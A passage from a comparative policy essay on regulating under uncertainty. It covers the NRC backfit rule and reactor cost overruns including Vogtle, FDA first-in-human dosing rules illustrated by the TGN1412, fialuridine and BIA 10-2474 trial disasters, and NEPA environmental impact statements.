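Owners complained that the NRC could impose new requirements on an approved plant without justifying the expense. In 1985 the NRC tightened its backfit rule, which limits when it can impose such requirements. A federal court struck down the new version in 1987 because it left unclear whether cost could limit even the minimum level of safety. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988, specifying that cost could limit only requirements beyond that minimum.

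A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended regulation, or from a new interpretation of an existing one. For recent plants, protection against backfits begins when the NRC issues the construction permit or combined licence. *Backfitting*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the NRC to show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant. Those costs can include shutting down an operating plant or delaying one under construction.

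The NRC does not have to meet these tests in three situations:

1. The plant does not comply with its licence, the regulations or the owner's written commitments.
2. The plant needs the change to provide adequate protection.
3. The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate protection.

According to NRC guidance, a change under one of these exceptions is still a backfit, but the staff justify it with a documented evaluation instead of a cost analysis. In an emergency, they can order the change first and write the evaluation afterwards. If a plant lacks adequate protection, the NRC must require a change, although it may consider cost when choosing between adequate solutions. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC relied on the adequate-protection exception when it ordered every US plant to prepare for the loss of all normal power and cooling.

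The rule protects an owner if the regulator later changes its view of what would be desirable, but not if the plant fails the existing standard. At the licence stage, the NRC can still review whatever the construction permit left open.

The difficult cases are precautions that go just beyond the minimum. Before the permit, the NRC can write a useful precaution into its general requirements while the design is still easy to change. After the permit, the same precaution has to pass a cost test at the plant, and the test gets harder to pass as more of the plant is finished. Justice Douglas worried in the Fermi 1 case that money already spent would influence the regulator, and the cost test partly makes that influence a matter of law.

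### What late changes cost, and who caused them

A late change to a reactor's design costs more than the new part alone. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, by Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an error in a component drawing. The supplier sends the drawing back, the designers revise it, the factory and the construction crews lose working time, and the owner pays for all of this while interest accumulates. A new safety requirement in the middle of construction would cause the same kinds of revisions, delays and costs.

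They estimate the interest with a simple formula:

financing cost = ½ × construction cost × years of construction × interest rate

The owner of a reactor borrows gradually during construction, so the interest is about half what it would be if the owner borrowed the whole sum at the start. A typical American reactor completed in 1987 cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months to build. The interest would be about $413 million at a 4% rate and $1.24 billion at 12%, which is closer to what utilities paid in the early 1980s. A stoppage at the very end costs more than an earlier one of the same length, because the owner has by then borrowed the whole sum. One idle year at that point would add roughly $100 million at 4% and $300 million at 12%.

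The case for blaming regulation starts with the 1970s and 1980s, when the NRC repeatedly ordered design changes during construction. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary facilities, made up 72% of the rise in the cost of a standard reactor between 1976 and 1987. The engineers who compiled the underlying data attributed much of this to new safety rules, constant redesign and preparation for inspections, but also listed poor coordination between design and construction, and low morale.

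Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined one component, the containment building, in more detail. Its cost rose between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures that interfered with work on site. They attributed about another 30% to research and development, which includes redesign for safety and for other reasons. The rest came mainly from falling productivity that no regulation had directly required. In one survey, workers blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools. The containment building's direct costs were 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant.

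Forsyth and colleagues compared a well-run project with a typical one, both completed in 1987. The typical project cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer. They divided the responsibility as follows.

| Party | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
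| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's 22.2% depends heavily on the assumption that the NRC is responsible for all the rework that resulted from starting with an incomplete design. That rework accounts for about 17 of the 22 percentage points, and Forsyth and colleagues acknowledge that designers would in practice share the blame. On the other hand, the model leaves out political and legal delays of the kind that ruined Shoreham. It also measures only the gap between a good project and a typical one, so a rule that made every plant equally more expensive would not show up.

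That gap is still good evidence that management affected costs. Among plants that entered service in the same year under the same regulator, the typical ones cost 74% more to build than the best. Forsyth and colleagues also cite a 1985 government analysis in which construction costs were 35% lower where the owner managed construction itself. Regulation probably explains much of why American reactors became expensive in general, while management probably explains much of why some became far more expensive than others.

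### Did the money already spent protect bad plants?

If sunk costs had no influence on the NRC, we would expect it to have sometimes refused to license a finished plant. It had never done so by the early 1980s, and it has issued no final refusal since. American regulators issued roughly 175 construction permits under the two-step process. Companies cancelled around 120 of the reactors they ordered, many before they had a permit.

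The closest case to a final refusal came in January 1984, when a licensing board denied a licence to the almost finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the quality of contractors' work. An appeal board ordered further hearings, and after extensive reinspection the licensing board approved the plant that October.

The NRC could stop a plant without refusing it a licence. In November 1982 it halted safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of quality control failures. The owners considered the plant 97% complete, but the estimated cost of inspecting and repairing it rose so much that they gave up in 1984 and converted it to burn coal. Zimmer is recorded as a cancellation, although an NRC order led to it. Most other cancellations had more to do with weak demand for electricity, high interest rates and rising costs, so they should not be counted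 as refusals by the NRC.

Two cases involving earthquake risk allow a more direct comparison. In 1964 PG&E abandoned a planned reactor at Bodega Head, north of San Francisco, after AEC staff concluded that the site was unsuitable. By then it had dug little more than a hole. At Diablo Canyon, the discovery of a major fault when most of the plant was built led to a reanalysis and a retrofit. These different outcomes are what one would expect if sunk cost mattered, but the sites also differed. Bodega Head was right beside the San Andreas fault, and the excavation had exposed a smaller fault under the reactor, which no strengthening could reliably protect against.

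The cases suggest that the NRC was willing to impose enormous costs on owners but very reluctant to tell them that a finished plant could never run. Some of that reluctance is reasonable, since repair is often possible and a finished plant is worth more than a planned one. But a regulator determined to find a repair may also accept a doubtful one, and the licensing record does not show how often that happened.

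### Vogtle 3 and 4

Part 52 was supposed to prevent such late surprises by settling the design first. Its first full trial was the construction of two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which received combined licences in February 2012. The licence for Unit 3 contained 875 ITAAC, the tests that a finished plant must pass before it loads fuel. In the *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024) of the NRC describe how the owner and the agency later cut these to 398 by merging or deleting some. The NRC reviewed another 364 completed ITAAC for Unit 4 and processed 195 requests to amend the licences.

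Some of the amendments had little to do with safety. One test specified nitrogen, and the owner needed formal permission to use compressed air, which worked equally well. Another required engineers to inspect cable sheaths in their final position before fuel loading, but nobody could install the sheaths until after loading. A batch of protective coating measured 99.88 pounds per cubic foot instead of the required 100, and the owner had to submit an analysis to justify using it.

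Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC did not unnecessarily delay construction. This is the agency's assessment of itself, but the dates partly support it. The owner reported on 29 July 2022 that Unit 3 had met all its ITAAC, and the NRC authorised operation five days later. Authorisation for Unit 4 took eight days. But the average review of an amendment had lengthened from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016 before managers set targets to shorten it. According to Forsyth and colleagues, the owners and contractors were already fighting in 2012 over $800 million in costs from late regulatory approvals. Those approvals mostly preceded the construction oversight that the NRC was assessing.

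The project itself had larger problems. According to Fortune (2023), a Department of Energy report found that work had begun with incomplete designs, that managers repeatedly set unrealistic schedules and that crews often had to redo defective work. A design can be complete enough for the NRC to judge its safety and still lack the detailed drawings that builders need. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, partway through construction. That year, the owners of two more AP1000s in South Carolina abandoned construction after spending about $9 billion.

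Vogtle's owners expected to spend $14 billion and start the reactors in 2016 and 2017, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). Unit 3 entered commercial service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, both about seven years late. The reactors cost the owners $31 billion, according to *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*, an Associated Press story carried by WABE. The total is nearly $35 billion when it includes the $3.7 billion Westinghouse paid to get out of the construction contract.

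## How does drug law decide on a first human dose, and what happens when the forecast fails?

When a prediction about a drug fails in its first trial, somebody has already taken the drug. The company has spent much less by then than a reactor's owner, who has usually spent most of the money before a prediction about the reactor fails. US law lets a company take this risk with volunteers on the basis of animal tests and a margin for error. The trial may begin without explicit approval if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days.

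### What a company files, and why it has to

Until 1962, an American company could send an unapproved drug to doctors for testing without telling the FDA. Merrell sent thalidomide, a sedative, to more than a thousand doctors while the FDA was still reviewing it, and the doctors gave it to about 20,000 patients. After thalidomide was found to cause severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required proof that a drug works and let the FDA set conditions for testing drugs on people. The FDA used this second power in 1963 to create the investigational new drug application (IND).

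The FDA added the 30-day wait by regulation in 1970. In 1987 it wrote its procedure for clinical holds into the regulations. *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, published by the FDA, records that a number of commenters objected to the criteria. According to the FDA, Congress put several of the existing rules into statute in 1997.

An IND is a legal exemption that lets the sponsor ship a drug for a trial without the approval it would need before sale. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) requires the sponsor to describe the drug's contents and manufacture, the results of animal and laboratory tests, and anything already known about its effects on people. The sponsor also files a protocol for each planned study, with the doses, the longest exposure and the monitoring, and usually an investigator's brochure, which lists the harms that the doctors running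 the trial should expect. An institutional review board, an ethics committee independent of the sponsor, must also approve each study.

The sponsor must conclude that the trial is reasonably safe and identify the people who evaluated the tests and reached that conclusion. The FDA does not have to find that the trial is safe. The NRC must do more for a construction permit, since it has to make four findings of its own and cannot issue the permit by staying silent.

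### Thirty days, and the power to stop

An IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the FDA tells the sponsor to go ahead. To prevent this, the FDA must order a clinical hold. For a first trial it can do so on any of these grounds:

1. The trial would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
2. The doctors named in the application lack the training or experience to run it.
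3. The investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
4. The application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
5. The trial concerns a life-threatening disease and, without good reason, excludes men or women who could have children.

The fourth ground does the most to make the 30-day rule workable, because FDA staff need only show that the sponsor has not supplied enough evidence to tell whether the drug is dangerous.

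FDA staff try to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. They can impose the hold by telephone and have up to 30 days to explain it in writing. If a trial is already running, the sponsor may not enrol anyone else, and patients normally stop taking the drug. Once the sponsor has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply, but the sponsor can no longer proceed if it hears nothing, and must wait for the FDA to lift the hold. If the FDA sees an immediate and substantial danger to health, it can terminate the IND at once and hear the sponsor's case afterwards.

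Trials usually proceed in three phases. Phase 1 generally gives the drug to between 20 and 80 people, to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients, usually no more than several hundred, and phase 3 extends the test to as many as several thousand. This is a form of staged exposure, in which the sponsor increases the dose, duration or number of people in steps and uses each step's results to decide on the next.

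The 30-day wait does not recur at each step. To exceed the dose in the protocol or add many more people, the sponsor must file an amendment and get the review board's approval, but it does not have to wait for the FDA to respond. The FDA therefore examines the start of a programme closely, and for much of the rest it relies on incoming reports and its power to order a hold.

The most urgent of those reports concern events that the sponsor did not forecast. If the drug may have caused an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven calendar days of hearing about it. For other serious, unexpected reactions, the sponsor has 15 days after determining that the case qualifies. "Unexpected" means that the investigator's brochure did not list the reaction, or listed a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis and a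 patient's liver tissue dies, the reaction is unexpected under the eCFR. The sponsor must also report new animal results that suggest a significant risk to people, and any clinically important rise in the rate of a listed reaction.

The sponsor has to write down the harms it expects before the trial, and the law requires a fast report whenever events are worse than that forecast. A company that listed every conceivable harm would have less to report, but it would also have to show that list to the FDA and the doctors running the trial.

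### From an animal's dose to a person's

The forecast that matters most in a first trial is the starting dose. FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) recommends a calculation for healthy adult volunteers. It is guidance, so sponsors may use another method if they can justify it. The steps are:

1. For each animal species, find the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harm compared with untreated animals. Toxicologists call this the no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL.
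2. Convert each of these doses to a human equivalent.
3. Take the lowest result, unless there is good reason to think that another species resembles humans more closely.
4. Divide by a safety factor, normally at least 10.
5. Compare the answer with the dose at which the drug has its intended effect in animals, and consider starting lower.

The conversion is necessary because small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones. The FDA assumes that doses are equivalent when they are the same in proportion to the surface area of the body, which gives this formula for doses in milligrams per kilogram:

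human equivalent dose = animal dose × (animal weight ÷ human weight)<sup>0.33</sup>

In practice, sponsors use standard divisors for a person weighing 60 kg. Suppose that one drug produced all three of the results that the FDA uses as examples:

| Species | Highest dose without harm | Divisor | Human equivalent | After safety factor of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rat | 50 mg/kg | 6.2 | 8 mg/kg | 0.8 mg/kg |
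| Dog | 15 mg/kg | 1.8 | 8 mg/kg | 0.8 mg/kg |
| Monkey | 50 mg/kg | 3.1 | 16 mg/kg | 1.6 mg/kg |

The company would start at no more than 0.8 mg/kg, or 48 mg for a 60 kg volunteer. If it had good grounds for relying on the monkey data, it could start at 96 mg.

The formula gives conservative doses even before anyone applies the safety factor. For cancer drugs, an exponent of 0.25 fits the data better than 0.33, but it would nearly double the human dose calculated from mice. The FDA kept 0.33, which gives lower doses.

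The factor of 10 has no derivation. FDA calls it a historically accepted value and expects it to cover several problems. People may be more sensitive than animals or absorb more of the drug, and animals cannot report symptoms such as headaches. The guidance recommends a larger factor if the harm in animals was irreversible or came without warning, if a small increase in dose made it much worse, or if the drug acts on a target that no earlier drug has been tested against in people. The size of the increase is mostly a matter of judgement.

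This arithmetic is based only on harm that the animal tests could have shown. If a drug injures people through a process that the animals lack, or one that takes longer than the test, the NOAEL does not reflect that risk. Dividing by 10 may still protect the volunteers, but only if the dose that would harm them is more than a tenth of the estimated safe dose.

### Fialuridine and the harm that came late

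Fialuridine was an antiviral drug that researchers hoped would cure chronic hepatitis B. In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health gave 15 patients 0.10 or 0.25 mg/kg a day in a phase 2 trial planned to last six months. The trial ran under an investigational new drug application (IND), so the FDA could have blocked it but did not.

The forecast looked good before the trial began. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks had tolerated doses a hundred times higher. In a pilot study, 43 patients had taken the drug for two or four weeks, and a first examination showed no damage to their livers. In the thirteenth week of the new trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but too late to prevent severe liver injury in seven patients. Five of them died,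 and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

The drug had become part of the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The injury built up for weeks before any signs appeared. Researchers later repeated the treatment in woodchucks infected with a similar virus. The animals seemed to benefit for eight weeks, but from the twelfth week they lost weight and showed the same kind of injury. A longer test in that species would probably have exposed the danger before the trial.

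Official reviewers disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the harm. An FDA task force concluded that earlier trials had contained warnings, including deaths that doctors had blamed on the patients' existing illnesses. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the same trials in 1995 and largely cleared the researchers. In hepatitis B, signs of liver inflammation can mean that the immune system is clearing the virus, so an early symptom of poisoning could look like evidence that the drug was working. This ambiguity partly excuses the individual doctors, and it is also why a sponsor needs to decide before the trial which results will count against the drug.

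### TGN1412 and the missing cells

TGN1412 was an antibody that bound to CD28, a receptor on the T cells of the immune system. A German company, TeGenero, hoped it would treat rheumatoid arthritis and some cancers by multiplying the T cells that restrain immune attacks. Cynomolgus monkeys had received 50 mg/kg a week for at least four weeks without apparent harm.

The trial took place in London, at a unit that the research company Parexel ran beside Northwick Park Hospital. British law required two approvals. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) judged the protocol, and a local ethics committee considered the volunteers' interests. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs both. The MHRA received TeGenero's application on 23 December 2005 and approved it about a month later. The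 MHRA's medical assessor called the balance of benefit and risk favourable and did not question the plan to treat a whole group within two hours. The ethics committee asked for an immunologist's opinion. A letter on TeGenero's own notepaper described the risk of a cytokine storm, a flood of the chemicals that drive inflammation, as low but not zero. The committee approved the trial in February.

On the morning of 13 March 2006, staff treated eight men at ten-minute intervals. Six received the antibody, at about 0.1 mg/kg, and two received a placebo. The last of the six received the antibody an hour after the first, and symptoms began within one to two hours of treatment. That night all six were in intensive care with failing organs. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, they all survived, but the worst affected lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

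TeGenero's first human dose of TGN1412 was well below the limit given by the standard calculation. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, which converts to a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg, and a safety factor of 10 reduces that to 1.6 mg/kg. For very large proteins, the FDA recommends using the animal dose without conversion, which would have permitted 5 mg/kg after the same safety factor. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, which was 1/16 of the first limit, 1/50 of the second and 1/500 of the monkeys' dose.

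*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* ruled out some commentators' early suspicion that the antibody bound less strongly to the monkeys' receptors. Sequencing the gene in 25 monkeys showed that the outer part of CD28, where the antibody attaches, was identical to the human version, and the antibody bound similarly to the T cells of both species. Yet the monkeys' T cells did not show the surge of calcium that signals activation.

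In 2010 researchers proposed the mechanism that most now accept, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. People have large numbers of effector memory T cells, which remain in the tissues after an infection and quickly release inflammatory chemicals if it returns. In humans these cells carry CD28, so the antibody activated them. The monkeys had CD28 on other cells but not on these, a difference that nobody knew about in 2006, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. The NOAEL was accurate for the monkeys, but they could not have the reaction that the antibody caused in people.

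The official inquiries mostly blamed the method. The MHRA found no fault with how the antibody was made or given, and attributed the injuries to "an unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans", *UK clinical trial disaster* reported. An expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff found the pre-trial testing inadequate even though it had met the rules then in force, according to Pharmafile's *Closer scrutiny for high-risk clinical trials* (2006).

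The reaction was not entirely unpredicted. TeGenero's documents mentioned a cytokine storm as a possibility, and Attarwala notes that several cytokines had risen moderately in the monkeys. The FDA's guidance also warned that antibodies may do harm through an exaggerated form of their intended effect. The sponsor and the regulators had identified the hazard but badly underestimated it, and they scheduled the morning's doses as if it would not occur.

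### BIA 10-2474 and the sixth dose

The French trial of BIA 10-2474 began with a safe dose and went wrong after more than 80 people had taken the drug. The Portuguese company Bial had designed the drug to block an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances, hoping to treat pain and other conditions. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* notes that other companies had already tested drugs with the same target in people. France's medicines agency, the ANSM, authorised the trial in June 2015, and an ethics committee approved it.

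Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, gave volunteers single doses of 0.25 to 100 mg and then daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days. Nobody suffered serious harm. In January 2016 it began giving six men 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man died on 17 January, and four of the others had neurological symptoms, some of them severe.

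The ANSM's expert committee concluded that the drug had caused the injuries, probably by acting on something other than its intended target. The committee criticised the jump from 20 to 50 mg, especially since a daily dose of 5 mg or less seemed to block the target enzyme completely. The gap between a tolerable and a fatal course was narrow, as the men on 20 mg had taken a total of 200 mg over ten days and the man who died had taken 250 mg over five. In 2017 other researchers found that the drug also blocks several enzymes that process fats in human nerve cells.

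A second inquiry, by the government's social affairs inspectorate, found that the approval had followed the rules but faulted Biotrial and Bial for their response to the first man's illness. Staff had dosed the other men without first finding out how ill he was, had not properly told them what had happened so that they could reconsider, and had informed the ANSM late. The approved protocol contained no clear rule requiring a pause. After so many uneventful doses, the staff presumably thought the illness had another cause.

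### What regulators changed

The British expert group wanted starting doses to depend on a drug's intended effect as well as the harm it does to animals. It endorsed an industry proposal called the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. The sponsor estimates the smallest dose expected to have any effect on human cells, and starts the trial at that dose or lower.

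For TGN1412, a rough version of this calculation takes a few lines. At equilibrium, the share of receptors that a drug occupies is

share occupied = C ÷ (C + K)

where C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. A 70 kg man given 0.1 mg/kg receives 7 mg, which in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma makes 2.8 mg per litre. For a molecule of this size that is about 19 nanomoles per litre. TeGenero had measured K at about 1.9, so the first dose would have occupied 19 ÷ 20.9, or roughly 90%, of the receptors. To occupy only 10%, the dose would have had to be about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received. Getting there from the monkey data would have taken a safety factor of about 16,000.

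This calculation uses only numbers that were available before the trial. It shows that the "low" starting dose was enough to produce nearly the maximum possible effect on the target, though not which cells would react.

The group also advised giving the first dose to one person and then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. The Royal Statistical Society agreed, and wanted every protocol to justify the length of the wait. It also thought a drug with a high estimated risk should not be given to healthy volunteers.

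The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline along these lines in 2007, and after the death in Rennes it adopted a revised version, the *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). The revision covers sentinel dosing, in which one person in the first group takes the drug before the rest, and staggering, which *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* defines as a specified period of observation between one person or small group and the next. Sponsors should decide beforehand on the highest exposure they will allow and the results that will stop the trial. They should also review safety data as the data arrive and set rules for moving to the next dose, according to EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017).

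If the TGN1412 trial had dosed one sentinel volunteer and waited a day before dosing the rest, one man would have gone to intensive care instead of six. Starting at the MABEL might have spared him too. Neither measure would have made much difference in Rennes, where the starting dose was safe and the harm appeared days into a course of treatment. There, a rule to stop all dosing as soon as one volunteer went to hospital would have spared the other five their last dose, and a dose ceiling tied to the drug's purpose might have prevented the 50 mg group altogether. In the fialuridine trial, the pause would have had to last three months to help.

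When companies applied the cautious MABEL approach to cancer drugs that stimulate the immune system, some began with doses far too low to help anyone, and dying patients who enrolled at those doses got little benefit. In 2016, FDA reviewers examined such trials and concluded that higher starting doses would often have been acceptable.

### How often the forecasts are wrong

In 2013, the FDA's main drug centre put about 9% of new INDs on hold. Many of the sponsors then supplied what was missing and went ahead. The figure probably understates the FDA's influence, since companies often consult its staff before filing and change their plans accordingly.

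Serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare. A British industry association counted 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 volunteers between 1992 and 2000, or about one for every 480 people. In 394 trials that Pfizer ran between 2004 and 2011, 34 of 11,028 volunteers had a serious event. None died, and about half of those events were unrelated to the drug or the trial procedures.

The Royal Statistical Society warned against taking too much comfort from such figures. If a typical trial enrolled 10 to 40 people and stopped at the first serious event, the British total could mean that 2% to 8% of trials had one. The totals also mix first trials with later ones. The society obtained details of 87 first-in-human trials from the MHRA. Serious and unexpected reactions had occurred in four of the 55 trials of conventional chemical drugs and two of the 32 trials of biological drugs. The four chemical-drug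 trials were all in cancer patients whose doses were meant to rise until they proved toxic. One of the two biological-drug trials was the TGN1412 trial.

After the disaster, an industry representative said there had been "tens of thousands of such trials without any major incident", as PharmaTimes reported. Most of those trials had tested conventional chemicals, so the reassuring base rate came from a different kind of drug. The MHRA had approved only about 40 first-in-human trials of antibodies since it took over the task in 2004. Even if the other 39 had all gone smoothly, that record would have been consistent with a true disaster rate as high as 7%.

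Forecasts that a drug will succeed are much less accurate. About 52% of the drugs that entered phase 1 between 2011 and 2020 moved on to phase 2. Of those, 29% reached phase 3, 58% of the phase 3 drugs led to an application for approval, and the FDA approved 91% of the applications. At these rates, about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Other counting methods give up to 14%.

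Animal tests predict many, but not all, of the toxic effects that drugs have in people. Twelve drug companies pooled their records on 150 compounds that had proved toxic to people. For 71% of the human toxicities, at least one animal species had shown a comparable effect. The figure was 43% for rodents alone and 63% for other species, mostly dogs and monkeys. Because the companies chose only compounds that had harmed people, the figures don't measure how often animal tests give false alarms.

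Bailey, Thew and Balls (2014), who favour alternatives to animal testing, used records on more than 2,000 drugs to measure how much animal results change the estimated chance of harm in people. When a drug harmed rats, mice or rabbits in a particular way, similar harm in people became much more likely, but when it did not, the chance of that harm in people hardly fell. A first trial nearly always relies on the absence of harm in animals, because the company has already lowered the dose until the animals were unharmed.

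### Replacing the animals

In 2022 Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests, allowing companies to offer other evidence. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would phase out much of the animal testing it had expected, beginning with antibodies. It wants companies to use computer models of how a drug behaves in the body, human cells, and organoids, which are small clusters of cells that imitate an organ. It said it aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. In December 2025 it published draft guidance that would let companies shorten or omit the six-month monkey studies for many antibodies.

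TGN1412 is a good argument for this policy. After the trial, British government scientists found that the antibody stimulated human white blood cells in the laboratory if they first dried it onto a plastic surface. When they added it to the cells in solution, as a standard test would, the cells showed almost no response. A cheap test on human cells could therefore have revealed the danger that tests on monkeys missed, but the scientists devised the version that worked because they already knew what they were looking for.

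Newer models have also done well at predicting liver damage. Emulate makes a chip in which human liver cells grow in small channels with fluid flowing past them. The company tested it on 27 drugs whose effects on people were already known, and it identified 87% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. Several of these drugs had looked safe in animals. Most animal tests do worse, but the sample was small and covered only one kind of harm. The chip also cannot show what a drug does to organs that are not on it, whereas an animal test, though crude, includes organs that nobody thought to check. In both TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474, the harm came from somewhere the developers had not looked.

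### How much does staged exposure explain?

More than nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, yet fewer than one healthy volunteer in 200 suffers serious harm. Staged exposure may explain some of the difference, but much of it arises because the two figures measure different predictions. Between 2013 and 2015, about half of the drugs that failed in phases 2 and 3 did so because they did not work well enough, and only about a quarter because they were unsafe. A drug that does not work counts as a failed forecast without hurting anyone. Companies also discard the compounds that poisoned their animals before human trials begin, and healthy adults under constant observation are the people most likely to recover from a bad reaction.

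No regulator has run a controlled comparison of staged and unstaged trials. The closest evidence comes from TGN1412, which a Russian company later acquired and tested again in healthy volunteers under another name. The company started at 0.0001 mg/kg, a thousandth of the London dose, and raised the dose in steps to 0.007 mg/kg. The antibody was as dangerous as before, and the volunteers had the same type of cells that had caused the disaster in London, but none of them had a cytokine storm. Starting low and taking small steps let the company find a tolerable range without putting anyone in intensive care. However, its researchers already knew about the hazard and had a laboratory test to guide them, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from cautious dosing alone.

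The other two disasters show the limits of staging. In Rennes, staging limited the harm to one group, but the uneventful earlier groups had also made the staff less suspicious. With fialuridine, the short pilot study was a stage, and patients passed it because the injury took longer to appear than the study lasted. Staged exposure protects people when harm appears before the next step, grows gradually with the dose, and leads someone to stop. Any attempt to stage an AI training run would have to meet the same conditions.

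When those conditions hold, staging can largely make up for a poor forecast. Toxicologists only have to find a first dose that is unlikely to do lasting damage to one person, rather than predict a drug's effects at the full dose in a thousand patients. In the TGN1412 trial, researchers failed at that easier task, then gave five more men the same dose before anyone could learn from its effects on the first.

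## What does an environmental impact statement bind, and how accurate are its forecasts?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in January 1970, requires a federal agency to publish its forecast of a project's effects before it acts. The Act contains very little about checking the forecast afterwards or correcting the project if it turns out worse than expected. It also has no equivalent of the stepwise dosing in drug trials, which lets a company that gets a forecast wrong limit the harm by stopping.

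### From exclusion to decision

NEPA applies to major federal actions, including private projects that need federal money, land or permission, which is why the NRC writes impact statements for reactors. The statute, reproduced in Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), requires the responsible official to describe the reasonably foreseeable effects, the harms the agency could not avoid if it went ahead, and a reasonable range of alternatives.

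The agency first decides how much analysis an action needs:

1. It can apply a categorical exclusion, a standing finding that a type of action, such as resurfacing a road, normally has no significant effect. The agency checks for unusual circumstances and does no further analysis.
2. It can write an environmental assessment, a short study. Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that agencies generally do this when they expect to find no significant impact or do not know how significant the effects will be. If the study finds none, the review ends there.
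3. It can prepare a full EIS.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees the Act, has estimated that agencies exclude about 95% of the actions they review and write full statements for fewer than 1%. For most federal actions, the only forecast is the one an agency made when it wrote the exclusion, which covers a whole class of projects and may be decades old.

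For a full statement, the agency announces its plans and asks the public which effects and alternatives it should study. It publishes a draft, takes comments and publishes a final version. It then issues a record of decision, which names the alternative it chose and explains why. Since 2023 a company has been able to write the statement for its own project under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it.

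### What a court can enforce

Congress did not say in the Act whether anyone could sue over a bad statement or a missing one. The courts settled this in 1971 in a case about two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The AEC had required an environmental statement to accompany each application through its review, but its licensing boards did not have to consider the statement unless someone at the hearing raised an environmental issue.

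A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this approach "makes a mockery of the Act". Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the boards had to weigh environmental costs themselves, even when nobody objected to the plant. Courts would enforce that procedure strictly, but would probably not overturn the agency's final balance unless it was arbitrary or clearly gave too little weight to the environment.

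The AEC had also wanted to postpone environmental changes at plants already under construction until their owners applied for operating licences. Wright objected that by then the changes might cost too much to make, and told the AEC to consider halting construction while it reviewed the plants. Justice Douglas had made a similar argument about safety ten years earlier, in his dissent in the Fermi 1 case. The AEC had to rewrite its rules and review many plants again, which held up licensing for months. The owner of Calvert Cliffs still finished both reactors, which entered service in 1975 and 1977.

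In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court settled how far the duty goes. The US Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort for up to 8,200 skiers on public land in Washington State. It expected development around the resort to pollute the valley's air and drive away some of its mule deer. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan to prevent this damage before issuing a permit.

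The justices reversed that ruling unanimously. Justice Stevens wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service had to discuss ways of reducing the damage in enough detail to show that it had evaluated them, but it did not have to adopt any. Stevens added that the agency could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd, as long as it followed the procedure. The developers eventually abandoned the project.

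A statement can also lead to firmer obligations. Under the government-wide rules in force at the time, an agency had to carry out any protective measure it committed to in its record of decision. The strength of the obligation therefore depended on what, if anything, the agency chose to commit to.

### What an agency must write about what it does not know

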